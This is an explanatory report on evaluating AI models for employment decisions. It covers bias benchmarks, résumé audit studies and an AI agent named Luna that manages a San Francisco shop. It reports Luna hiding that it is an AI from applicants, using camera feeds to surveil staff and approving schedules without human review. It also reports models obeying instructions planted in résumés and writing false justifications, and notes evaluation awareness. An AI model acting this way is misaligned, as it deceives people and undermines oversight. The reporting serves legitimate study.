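Accuracy is the share of correct answers. The bias score measures which way the answers lean. Suppose that a model names a person in *n* answers, and that *b* of these fit the stereotype. For the versions that give the answer, Parrish and colleagues define the score as

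*s* = 2*b*/*n* − 1

The score, *s*, is 0 if half the named answers fit the stereotype, 1 if all do and −1 if none does. For the ambiguous versions, the score is *s* multiplied by the share of questions the model got wrong, because bad guesses can do little harm if the model rarely guesses.

Mythos 5.1 scored −0.91% on questions where the text gave the answer and 0.03% where it didn't. Anthropic attributes the slightly negative score to the model's tendency to avoid naming the correct person when doing so would confirm a stereotype. The other score was almost bound to be near zero because the model almost always answered "unknown".

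A model can get a low bias score because it rarely guesses, even if most of its guesses follow a stereotype. On ambiguous questions, Sonnet 5's accuracy was 98.6% and its bias score was 0.55%. If Anthropic uses the original formula, dividing 0.55 by the 1.4% of wrong answers gives *s* ≈ 0.39, which means about seven in ten of the model's wrong guesses followed the stereotype. How much this matters for a performance review depends on how often a review makes the model guess.

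### How a decision-scenario test works

BBQ tests how a model describes people, but an employer wants the model to help make decisions about them. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic built a test closer to the employer's use in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). The test had four steps.

1. The researchers had a language model propose 70 kinds of decision about people, in areas such as lending, housing and work, and write a short case for each. Every case ended in a yes-or-no question, with "yes" as the good outcome for the person.
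2. They left blanks in each case for the person's age, gender and race, and filled them with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races. This produced 135 versions of each case, or 9,450 in all. In another set of prompts, names hinted at race and gender without stating them.
3. They put the questions to Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, and recorded the probability *p* that it assigned to "yes".
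4. They converted each probability into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and used a regression to estimate how far each characteristic moved the result from that of a 60-year-old white man.

If Claude gave that man a 50% chance of a "yes", his log-odds would be 0. If it gave an otherwise identical woman 60%, hers would be about 0.41, and the discrimination score would be the difference, 0.41.

Without special instructions, Claude 2 favoured women and non-white people over the baseline and disfavoured people older than 60. These gaps shrank a great deal when the researchers added instructions, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal. The researchers did not endorse using models for the decisions they tested.

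The test had weaknesses as a guide to employment, because each case was a tidy paragraph about one person, while managers often compare several people using messy records. But it did measure whether a personal characteristic changed a decision, which BBQ doesn't. BBQ is the only demographic test in the bias section of Anthropic's September 2026 card, and it is older than the study.

### Whether the scores support the use

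Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular conclusion from a test score, so the same test can be valid for one conclusion and not for another. Passing a driving theory exam is good evidence that someone knows the road signs, but not that they can reverse a lorry. Similarly, BBQ can be a sound test of stereotyping in short texts without being good evidence that a model is safe for rating staff. At least six things would have to be true for Mythos 5.1's BBQ score to support the conclusion that it is safe for that use.

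1. The test resembles the work. It doesn't, because choosing among three answers about two strangers is very different from weighing a year of records and giving a number. Worse, the model earned its 100% by answering "unknown", and a rating form from one to five has no box for that. A manager who insists on a number takes away the answer that made the model look unbiased.

2. The test covers the ways in which a rating can go wrong. BBQ covers stereotypes about characteristics such as age, race, gender and disability. A model could get every question right and still misread a sales figure, penalise people whose managers write terse notes, or give the same employee a three on Monday and a four on Tuesday.

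3. The test reveals people's characteristics in the way that workplace records do. BBQ states them outright, and the book club example even prints the ages in capitals. A personnel file is more likely to contain a graduation year, a name or a gap for parental leave. The 2023 study went some way towards this by using names.

4. The employer's setup behaves like the one the developer tested. Anthropic ran BBQ without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a vendor or employer normally adds. Other results in Anthropic's card show how much these instructions can matter. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately 60% of the time without a system prompt and 94% of the time with the one from Anthropic's own chatbot. On elections the prompt made almost no difference (90% without and 88% with). So nobody can assume that a vendor's HR prompt leaves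 the BBQ score unchanged, or know without testing which way it would move.

5. The model doesn't treat the test as a test. BBQ has been public since 2021, so its questions may well be in the training data. Models can also notice that someone is evaluating them. OpenAI acknowledged this problem for its alignment tests in September 2026, when it added to the Astra card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It advised reading the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness. The warning applies at least as strongly to a test that every developer has had five years to study.

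6. A small average bias stays small once the employer acts on the scores. This depends on the threshold. Suppose that ratings follow a bell curve and that an employer puts anyone below a fixed score on an improvement plan, which catches 10% of most groups. If the model marks one group down by a fifth of a standard deviation, which would be hard to notice in any single review, about 14% of that group falls below the line. Its members are then 40% more likely to end up on a plan.

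The first two conditions are not met. The third is only partly met, and the other three depend on information a BBQ score doesn't provide. The score can still help rule out models, because one that did badly on BBQ would be a poor choice for rating anyone.

Developers run more realistic tests for some risks. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams work with the model on demanding scientific tasks, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of the 16 participants in the virus exercise said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The exercise also showed that the model was good at reviewing literature but poor at judging which technical details mattered. A performance review also consists mostly of deciding which details matter, and a multiple-choice test would be unlikely to expose a weakness in that skill. Anthropic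 runs these exercises because biological weapons could kill a great many people, which is a sensible reason to prioritize them. The method therefore exists, but Anthropic has not reported using it with managers.

Anthropic also has a simpler test that could serve as a template. To check whether Claude follows the usage policy on elections, the company uses 300 requests that break the policy and 300 harmless ones, both drawn from patterns in real use. Mythos 5.1 responded safely to 99.67% of the requests that break the policy and refused none of the harmless ones. A similar set for employment would be harder to write. A request for election disinformation is usually recognisable from its wording, but a request to rank eight employees may comply with or breach the policy depending on whether anyone reviews the ranking afterwards.

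### The worker as a third party

Most of the harms in the system cards fall on users, the victims of malicious users, or the public at large. For example, a user in distress might get bad advice, or a hacker might take over a user's agent. The tests on weapons, fraud and child abuse deal with malicious users, and the election tests deal with harm to the public. An employee who gets an unfair performance review doesn't fit well into any of these groups, because the employee isn't the user and the manager usually means no harm.

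Both developers test whether their models mislead users. These tests would not catch a review that is unfair to an employee but says exactly what the manager wanted, because the manager is the user and has not been misled. Similarly, if a manager writes "I think he's coasting, can you draft something?" and the model flatters the manager by agreeing, the manager gets a pleasant answer and the harm falls on the employee. A sycophancy test that measures only the effect on the user would miss most of that harm.

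It also affects which mistakes developers hear about. OpenAI tests Astra for hallucinations, or invented facts, partly on cases that users have flagged, which is a good way to find errors that users notice. A manager may well notice a wrong sales figure, but is less likely to question an invented remark that an employee "struggled with deadlines" if it matches the manager's own impression. The employee would spot the error immediately, but never sees the output unless the employer shares it, and has no button to flag it.

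OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol in high-severity cases where the danger comes from the context rather than from an explicitly harmful request. This could help workers, because harm to them nearly always comes from context. But a model can recognise that harm only if the context is in the conversation, and a manager who wants a quick draft has little reason to supply it.

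### What the models owe people who are not users

Developers also publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Anthropic trains Claude towards the values in Claude's constitution, and OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Both discuss people outside the conversation, but neither gives them the same standing as users.

The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 uses "principals" to mean those whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Everyone else is a non-principal. Claude should still care about non-principals' wellbeing and weigh harm to third parties when deciding whether to help. Anthropic gives the example of a negotiation, in which Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. Claude is in a similar position when a manager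 uses it to write a performance review, except that the worker being reviewed is not part of the conversation.

The constitution also includes protections that operators can't remove. One is that Claude should refuse to take part in clearly illegal actions against users, including unlawful discrimination and privacy violations. This protection covers only users, so other affected workers have to rely on Claude's general concern for fairness, privacy and the law, which Claude weighs against being helpful.

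OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, ranks instructions in a chain of command from OpenAI to developers to users. An affected worker has no place in this chain. But OpenAI's stated aims include preventing serious harm to "users or others", and it wants its models to protect people's privacy, avoid sycophancy, treat similar cases alike, and not discriminate on protected traits without a legal and contextual justification. A model that followed all this would give two employees with the same record the same rating, even if the manager wanted different ones.

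A developer could therefore argue that its models already protect workers, without any test or rule specific to employment. The argument has force because no developer can test for every job, and a model with a general concern for third parties might act well in situations that nobody foresaw. If a manager asks for a pretext to dismiss a pregnant employee, a well-trained model should refuse. The model is also part of every such conversation, including those on personal accounts that the employer knows nothing about, whereas no contract or HR department can cover them all.

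The argument is much weaker for ordinary requests, because concern for someone is of little use without information about them. In the first section's example, a manager's notes leave out the three months an employee spent training colleagues. Claude could care a great deal about this employee and still suggest a two out of five, since nothing in the notes looks wrong. It could help by asking what else the employee did that year, or by declining to suggest a number from so little evidence, though either response would make the tool slightly more annoying for the manager.

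The documents also describe intended behaviour, which models follow inconsistently. In its behavioural audit, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 cooperates with human misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5. It was also more willing than other recent Claude models to state something it knew to be false when a system prompt told it to and the harm seemed low. A vendor's prompt that asks for "positive, confident" explanations of every rating is roughly this kind of instruction. Whether the harm seems low depends on how well the model can imagine the worker being rated.

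## How workplace details change a model's judgments of people

An employer that uses a model gives it the employer's own job description, rating scale, company rules and records. Hiring experiments show that these details can change which candidate a model prefers. The clearest effects come from the kind of answer the employer asks for and the order in which it lists the candidates. The evidence on racial and gender bias is less clear. Current models show little of it in simple tests, but models from 2024 and 2025 became biased when researchers added realistic details about a company. Nearly all of this research concerns job applicants rather than current employees.

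Most of the experiments adapt a method economists use to study human employers. Researchers take one résumé, change a single detail, such as the name, and compare the responses. If the responses differ consistently, the detail must be the cause.

### Scores, verdicts and checklists

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested how much the form of the answer matters. They chose 14 jobs in India, in information technology, law, hospital management, medicine and education. For each job, a model wrote a résumé that met every requirement and no more. The researchers then made 14 altered copies of each résumé, for a total of 210 résumés. Seven of the copies lacked one to three required qualifications, such as evidence that a software engineer knew SQL, a database language. The other seven had one to three extra qualifications that the employer would like. Fifteen people who worked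 in these fields compared some pairs of résumés, and about 80% of their judgments matched the intended order.

Four open-weight models assessed each résumé 20 times. The researchers asked for six kinds of answer: a yes-or-no shortlisting decision, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of four. The table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, for which the model's average answer moved in the right direction after three changes to the résumé.

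| Model | Three required qualifications removed: yes/no | 1–5 | 0–100 | Three extra qualifications added: yes/no | 1–5 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 14 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 10 | 14 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 13 | 14 | 0 | 4 | 14 |

Removing qualifications from a résumé nearly always lowered its score out of 100, but often left the yes-or-no decision unchanged. For the software engineering job, the average score MiniMax gave fell from 72 to 59.5 when the résumé lost three required qualifications, but the model still shortlisted it every time. Unchanged yes-or-no decisions are weaker evidence of a problem when qualifications are added, because a résumé that already gets a "yes" can't get a better result.

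The checklist should have been the easiest format to verify, since it records only whether each qualification is present. All four models reliably detected added qualifications, but the rate at which they detected the removal of a required one ranged from 26% for MiniMax to 87% for DeepSeek. An employer could easily trust a checklist more than a single score, even when several of the ticks are wrong.

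The same score means different things in different models. Roy and colleagues looked for the score that best separated each model's "yes" decisions from its "no" decisions. It was 53 for MiniMax, 56 for Nemotron, and 73 for both DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. An employer that shortlists everyone above 60 and then switches models could change its hiring standard without meaning to.

The models also applied their own weighting to the job requirements. For the software engineer, the employer had listed both SQL and automated testing as required. Removing the evidence of SQL lowered GPT-OSS's score by about 20 points, while removing the evidence of automated testing lowered it by about 4. DeepSeek's score rose by 2 points when the evidence of testing was removed.

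This is good evidence that the format matters, but it comes from artificial résumés and from models that few managers use directly. The test did not include ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, the tools managers named most often in the Resume Builder poll. The experiment also can't show whether the high-scoring candidates would have been good at the job.

### The order of candidates

Anyone who asks a model to compare people has to list them in some order. Roy and colleagues showed each pair of résumés in both orders, and all four models picked the stronger candidate more often when that candidate came second. They measured a gap of 58% for Nemotron and 45% for DeepSeek, and both picked the stronger candidate less than half the time when that candidate came first. In groups of four, the strongest candidate did best when listed last.

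Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found the opposite tendency in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They had five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rank groups of four applications. On average, the first application in the list gained about a tenth of a place, a small advantage but at least as large as any effect of race or gender they measured in the rankings.

Candidate quality may explain part of the conflict. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026), in *Fragile preferences*, sorted résumés for four professions into four levels of quality. The models tended to choose the first of two strong candidates but the second of two weak ones, and the point at which the preference switched varied by model. The résumé tests used small, older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the pattern may not hold for newer ones.

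An order effect would do little harm if it only broke ties between equally good candidates. Yin and colleagues tested whether this was so by varying the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer each time, and a strong order effect can hide any preference between the candidates. At a higher temperature, the answers vary. If the model then picks one candidate clearly more than half the time over many tries, with each order used equally often, it prefers that candidate. The researchers found cases in which the order led a model to pick the candidate it otherwise ranked lower.

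Shuffling the list spreads the advantage of position evenly, but the better of two candidates can still lose because of where they appeared. A manager can at least ask the model again with the order reversed, and distrust the answer if it changes.

### Company details that brought out bias

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began by testing models on real résumés from people in information technology. They changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman and asked the models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. When the prompt contained little else, race and gender made almost no difference to the models' answers.

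The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured Black candidates over white ones, with gaps in interview rates of 6% to 9%. The gap for Mistral Small, an open-weight model, rose from 2% to 11%. Across all the tests, the largest gap was 12%, and whenever a bias appeared it favoured Black candidates and women.

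Small changes to the prompt removed or restored the bias. When the models had to reason before answering, Meta's details no longer produced a measurable gap. The gap returned when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The bias persisted even after the researchers deleted the language about diversity taken from Meta's careers page. Leaving out names didn't solve the problem either, because models also favoured candidates who belonged to an alumni group of a historically Black college.

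The models' explanations did not reveal these effects. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the candidate's race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks greatly reduced the bias in open-weight models by altering the models' internal representations of race and gender as they ran, which kept the gap below 2.5% in every setting. A developer could do the same to its own models, as could an employer that runs an open-weight model itself. A manager with a ChatGPT account can't alter the model this way and has to rely on instructions like the ones that failed in this experiment.

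Extra context does not always change a model's judgments. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) added real job advertisements to their GPT-3.5 prompts and got much the same results as without them. Karvonen and Marks's prompts generally lacked detailed job descriptions, and the models they tested are now more than a year old. Still, their experiment is strong evidence that a model that gives fair results with a bare prompt may not do so with an employer's prompt.

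### Why studies of bias disagree

The most careful recent test found almost no bias. Vohra and Ravikiran took 12 applications in each of three fields (hiring, lending and medical triage) and put 40 names on each. The models rated the applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked them in groups. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Black job applicants scored about 0.05 points higher than white ones on the five-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance.

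Roy and colleagues put Indian surnames on résumés and found no significant difference between surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes and other surnames. In a parallel test with names typical of five ethnic groups in the United States, three of the four models showed no significant differences, but the fourth, Nemotron, showed 29. For example, it gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

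Earlier results were less reassuring. In 2024, researchers at the University of Washington reported that three models ranking résumés favoured white-associated names 85% of the time. An and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés out of 100 and found that women scored higher than similar men, while Black men scored lower than similar white men. They later extended the study to GPT-4o and three other models. According to their summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), all five models favoured women and most gave Black men lower scores. The differences in GPT-3.5's scores were under half a point, but if an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, a Black man would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to be accepted than a similar white man.

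Part of the disagreement comes from changes in the models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models the same test, with 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in a Black- or white-sounding name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, called back applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often, slightly worse than the 1.6-point gap economists had found among large American employers. All the later models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points. Most of them also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap on race or gender. The trend is plausible, but it starts from a single model, GPT-3.5.

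| Study | Models | Answer requested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5, later four others | Score, 0–100 | Women higher; Black men mostly lower |
| Karvonen and Marks | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and others | Interview, yes or no | Almost no gap in bare prompts; up to 12% in favour of Black and female candidates with company details or a "top 10%" rule |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 models, 2023–2026 | Callback, yes or no | The 2023 model favoured white and male names; later ones showed no clear gap or the reverse |
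| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five recent models | Rating, yes or no, ranking | No significant gap |
| Roy and colleagues | Four open-weight models | Score, 0–100 | No caste gap; ethnic and gender gaps in one model |

Studies of the same model also conflict, so newer models can't be the whole explanation. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé tests of the same version of ChatGPT, one of which found extensive bias by race and gender while the other found none. GPT-3.5 favoured women when An and colleagues asked it for a score, but favoured men when Gao and colleagues asked it for a yes or no. The two teams also used different résumés and possibly different versions of the model, so the answer format may not be the only cause.

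A study that reports results only by race could also miss differences between men and women of the same race. In An and colleagues' first study, Black candidates as a whole scored only 0.07 points below white candidates, but Black women scored more than 0.3 points above white men, and Black men scored more than 0.3 points below them.

Researchers also choose different baselines. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares named résumés with an identical one without a name. Some models scored the named résumés lower than the nameless one, and others scored them higher. A model that marks down every named candidate equally would look fair if researchers compared only one group with another, but it would be unfair in a pool where some applicants had removed their names.

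Side-by-side tests are also hard to interpret. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed a model four identical applications under four names, it declared a tie every time. It did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't show that the model was hiding a preference about race. When asked to explain the request's purpose in their own words, the models described 89% of these comparisons as tests of fairness or bias. The figure fell to 2% when the researchers disguised the comparison by mixing applications of different quality. Forbidding ties between identical applications produces a ranking, but it may mostly reflect the order in which the applications were listed.

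Names are an imperfect signal of race because they also suggest class, age or foreignness. Yin and colleagues found that models favoured some names over others even after allowing for the demographic group. Mistakes in a study's design can also produce apparent bias. In one part of their study, Vohra and Ravikiran at first saw a penalty of about 0.3 points for Black names, but those names were on weaker applications, and the penalty vanished when the researchers corrected for this.

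Finally, bias may depend on what the employer asks the model to judge. *FAIRE* (2025) reports significant racial differences in scores, especially on subjective criteria such as cultural fit and personal traits. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) finds that a model gave little direct weight to gender or ethnicity, but the way it scored candidates still varied with both. A test that measures only an overall bonus or penalty could miss this.

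Together, the studies suggest that the average effect of race or gender is probably close to zero when a current model is given a short, plain prompt. They provide much less evidence about an employer's actual setup. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts without company details, so they didn't test whether the bias that Karvonen and Marks found would reappear in newer models.

A small average can also hide large differences between individuals. GPT-OSS gave the same software résumé a score of 85 whether the applicant was named "Pooja Nadar" or "Pooja Duraisamy". After Roy and colleagues removed two qualifications from the résumé, Nadar scored 55 and Duraisamy 78. They chose this example after seeing the results, and other examples showed the opposite pattern, so it is better evidence of unstable scoring than of caste bias. Whatever the cause, a real applicant with the lower score could lose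 the job.

### Models that prefer text written by AI

Many applicants now write their applications with the same models that employers use to read them. This can give them an advantage unrelated to their ability. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, collected 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common, and had several models write their own versions. When the same models judged the résumés, most of them strongly preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the résumé, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the preference by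 17% to 63%.

If every applicant uses AI, an applicant's advantage depends on which model they choose. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for 500 candidates, and nine of those models score the candidates from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letters, candidates scored 0.45 points above average with letters from the most popular writer, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 0.53 below with letters from the least popular. The models that scored below average were small ones that people can run free on a laptop, so applicants who don't pay for a subscription may be at a disadvantage.

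The preferences shrank when the evaluators also saw the candidate's CV, and no writer then gained more than 0.12 points on average. But in the worst pairing of writers, about two of 25 strong candidates still fell behind weaker ones because of which model wrote their letter.

The CV also changed which evaluator was fairest. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most swayed by the choice of writer when given only the letters, but the least swayed when given both documents. DeepSeek V3.2 was more biased with the CV than without it. An employer therefore can't pick the most neutral model from a general ranking, because the ranking depends on which documents the models are given.

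### Who may change the rules

An employer's setup also determines whose instructions a model follows. A recruiter may be allowed to apply the hiring criteria but not waive any of them, while an HR administrator may be allowed to do both. Applicants shouldn't be able to change the criteria, but some put instructions to the model in their résumés.

Roy and colleagues tested whether their four models followed these limits. When the prompt contained only the hiring rule, the models complied with unauthorised requests from insiders about 65% of the time. This fell to about 1% when the software gave the model each user's permissions and clearly marked off the user's request. Separating the résumé text from the model's instructions could cut compliance with instructions inside résumés from about 96% to under 6%.

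The protections worked better on some models than on others. One worked well for MiniMax and DeepSeek, but Nemotron still followed instructions in résumés. A protection can also be too strict, since a model that refuses every exception would block those HR has approved. With the best protection against insiders, three of the four models carried out every authorised request.

In all 93 cases where an unauthorised request reversed the model's decision, the written justification had a new problem. For example, it might include a claim that the candidate met a requirement when the résumé gave no evidence of it. Someone who read only the justification could think the candidate was qualified and not know that an unauthorised request had changed the decision.

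These results suggest that HR software with proper access controls is safer than an ordinary chatbot. A manager who pastes a résumé into a chat usually hasn't told the model who may change the criteria or which text to treat only as evidence.

### Rating people who already work there

Researchers have done far less work on how models judge existing employees than on how they judge job applicants. *BiasLab* (2026), which tests models on workplace and HR topics, describes the evidence on bias beyond age and gender as scarce. Hiring is easier to study because résumés are short and fairly standard, while personnel records are long, confidential and different at every company. Economists had also already worked out how to run hiring experiments.

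One recent experiment does involve choosing between working staff. In an audit of AI-assisted nursing allocation, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked three models to choose nurses for home visits. Each request described two equally qualified nurses, a man and a woman, labelled Candidate A and Candidate B. The model scored both out of 100 and then chose one. The researchers swapped the labels so that each nurse was Candidate A half the time.

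For visits that didn't involve intimate care, the models chose Candidate A in all 288 cases, although they had given both nurses the same score in 285 of them. Men and women got equal shares of the work only because the researchers had swapped the labels between them. A real system that always listed the same nurse first would have sent that nurse on every such visit. The prompt may have encouraged the models to choose A by using "A" in its sample answer, and it didn't allow ties. But managers often forbid ties too. A director who wants forty people ranked for layoffs is asking the model to make many such choices between people it may not be able to tell apart.

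For six kinds of intimate care, the researchers also varied the patient's gender. Changing the patient from a woman to a man switched the model's choice from the female nurse to the male nurse in 57 of 108 matched cases, and never the reverse. Female patients got a female nurse 97% of the time. No patient had stated a preference in the prompt, though many might want a nurse of their own gender. A hospital using such a system could end up dividing work by gender without adopting a policy to do so.

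Other evidence concerns how models rate work rather than how they make decisions about workers. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compares feedback written by teaching assistants with feedback written by a model. Compared with human raters, the model rated the assistants' feedback lower and its own higher. If this carries over to offices, an employee who writes their own reports could get a worse rating than a colleague who has the model write them.

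Models may also be harsher or more lenient than the people who know the work. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares ratings from 33 AI judge setups with workers' ratings of responses to tasks from their occupations. On a nine-point scale, 29 of the setups gave lower average ratings than the workers did. Claude Opus 4.7 was the harshest, averaging 3.2 points below the workers. GPT-OSS-120B came closest to the workers' average, at 0.12 points above it, but it accepted 78% of the responses while the workers accepted 61%, because its ratings were bunched near the pass mark. The study was not about employees' performance, but it shows that a model whose average rating is about right can still pass far too many or too few people.

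Ratings that bunch in the middle of the scale could be a particular problem in performance reviews, which often use only five grades. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) notes that several researchers have seen models avoid the ends of a scale, though mostly when rating text such as summaries and dialogue. A model that gives nearly everyone a three would hide both excellent and poor work. Pay might then depend on small differences that the model can't measure reliably.

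None of these experiments tested whether a model would rate an employee fairly from a year's records. Researchers could adapt the method that Roy and colleagues used for résumés to test this. They could take a manager's notes, add that the employee spent three months training new colleagues, and see whether the rating went up. They could then change the employee's name, the order of the notes, or the manager's opening remark, none of which should affect the rating.

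## Documented cases of models doing managers' work

Many American managers have told pollsters that a chatbot helped them choose whom to promote or dismiss, but few of those decisions have been made public in detail. The conversations are private, employees usually don't know about them, and employers have little reason to publicise questionable decisions. The best documented case is an experimental shop in San Francisco that wanted attention and has an AI agent manage its staff. Two cases from 2025 involve more conventional employers. Journalists uncovered one at a US government agency, and a lawsuit exposed the other at a video game company.

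### A shop with an AI manager

The startup Andon Labs tests AI agents by giving them real businesses to run. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a small shop that sells books, candles, prints and games. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the lab signed a three-year lease, gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff.

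Andon Labs legally employs everyone in the shop and guarantees their pay. At the launch, the company wrote, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," though Fortune (2026) notes that the company added "For now."

Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude, but accounts differ on the version. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), a reprint from the business magazine Inc., names Claude Opus 4.8. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, from December, shows a tablet in the shop that lists Claude Fable 5.2. Andon Labs has probably upgraded Luna as new models came out. If so, the model that judged the staff changed at least once while their boss was still called Luna, and different models can judge the same person differently.

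Anthropic had already worked with Andon Labs on Project Vend, in which an agent called Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. In a second phase, a better model and better tools improved the finances, but Anthropic still found the agent naive about contracts, security threats and impostors. Anthropic had therefore considered shopkeeping as a use, but the project taught it mostly about money and customers, and much less about managing a shop's employees.

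Andon Labs judged in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its agents, which then ran seven vending machines in company offices, were not ready to manage businesses alone. About eight months later, it gave Luna a shop with staff.

#### Hiring

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone, and offered some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. It rejected computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, citing their lack of retail experience, as a human shop manager might well do.

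Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. Its stated reason was that saying so in the job listing "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Some may well have lost interest, which is a good reason to tell them before they apply.

When Luna tried to hire a painter for the shopfront, it picked one in Afghanistan, apparently because it had trouble with a location menu on Yelp.

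#### Rotas, pay and cameras

In Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name from 13 days after the shop opened, the agent says it approved changes to staff schedules without asking a person first. The day after the opening, Luna lost the rota and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in. It also approved a seven-day working week that may have broken California labour law, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised an article in the technology publication The Decoder. California can require extra pay for a seventh consecutive day, so an employee could have lost money because the agent didn't know the rule.

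Luna sees the shop through still images from its security cameras. After seeing a worker on a phone, it tightened the rules on phone use. Shops usually install cameras to deter thieves, but Luna used its access to the images to supervise staff. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists surveillance of employees and false statements about the shop among Luna's faults. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it adds little to the evidence.

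An April headline on the local news site SFist said that Luna was paying female employees less. The shop had only about three employees, too few to tell bias from differences in experience, hours or negotiation.

An AI manager that goes offline can also leave staff unable to work. In June, two people from the digital psychiatry division of a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs from a shop while Luna, its AI manager, was offline. The employee on duty couldn't take any form of payment because nobody had authorised it. A human manager can usually put someone else in charge of the till when absent. The visitors spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, and the mugs arrived broken.

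Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona manages the staff. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent posted the job, screened résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. Fortune reports that the café passed a labour inspection, which is some evidence that an AI manager can meet an employer's basic obligations, at least while a lab is monitoring it.

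### Seventeen late arrivals

Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before it hired the worker it later recommended dismissing. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. The employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. On one of those 17 shifts, the employee was working alone and the shop opened 68 minutes late. TechFeed reports that Luna formally recorded only six of the late arrivals and did not comment on the other eleven.

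Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, reports that an employee asked Luna, the AI store manager, for permission to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then withdrew permission, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, the employee said they were leaving to go to the store, and Luna replied "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

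Luna didn't apply its own rules because the handbook had, in Andon Labs' word, "disappeared" from its memory. A model works only from the text that its software gives it. An agent that runs for months produces far more text than the model can take in at once, so it saves notes and looks them up later. If nothing prompts it to look up a rule, the rule has no effect. Andon Labs considers this a typical weakness of current agents, which are good at following direct instructions but poor at acting on old information without a reminder.

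The published accounts suggest that the dismissal then happened in five steps.

1. Someone at Andon Labs told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit".
2. Luna found the handbook and recommended a warning. TechFeed describes this as a verbal warning, while Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* calls it a formal one.
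3. The lab's staff told Luna that the employee had already had formal conversations about these problems, including a written warning.
4. Luna checked the full history and recommended dismissal. It cited lateness, breaches of the spending rules, ignored instructions and unreliability. It also offered an alternative, a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.
5. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna had advised them to do it in a conversation.

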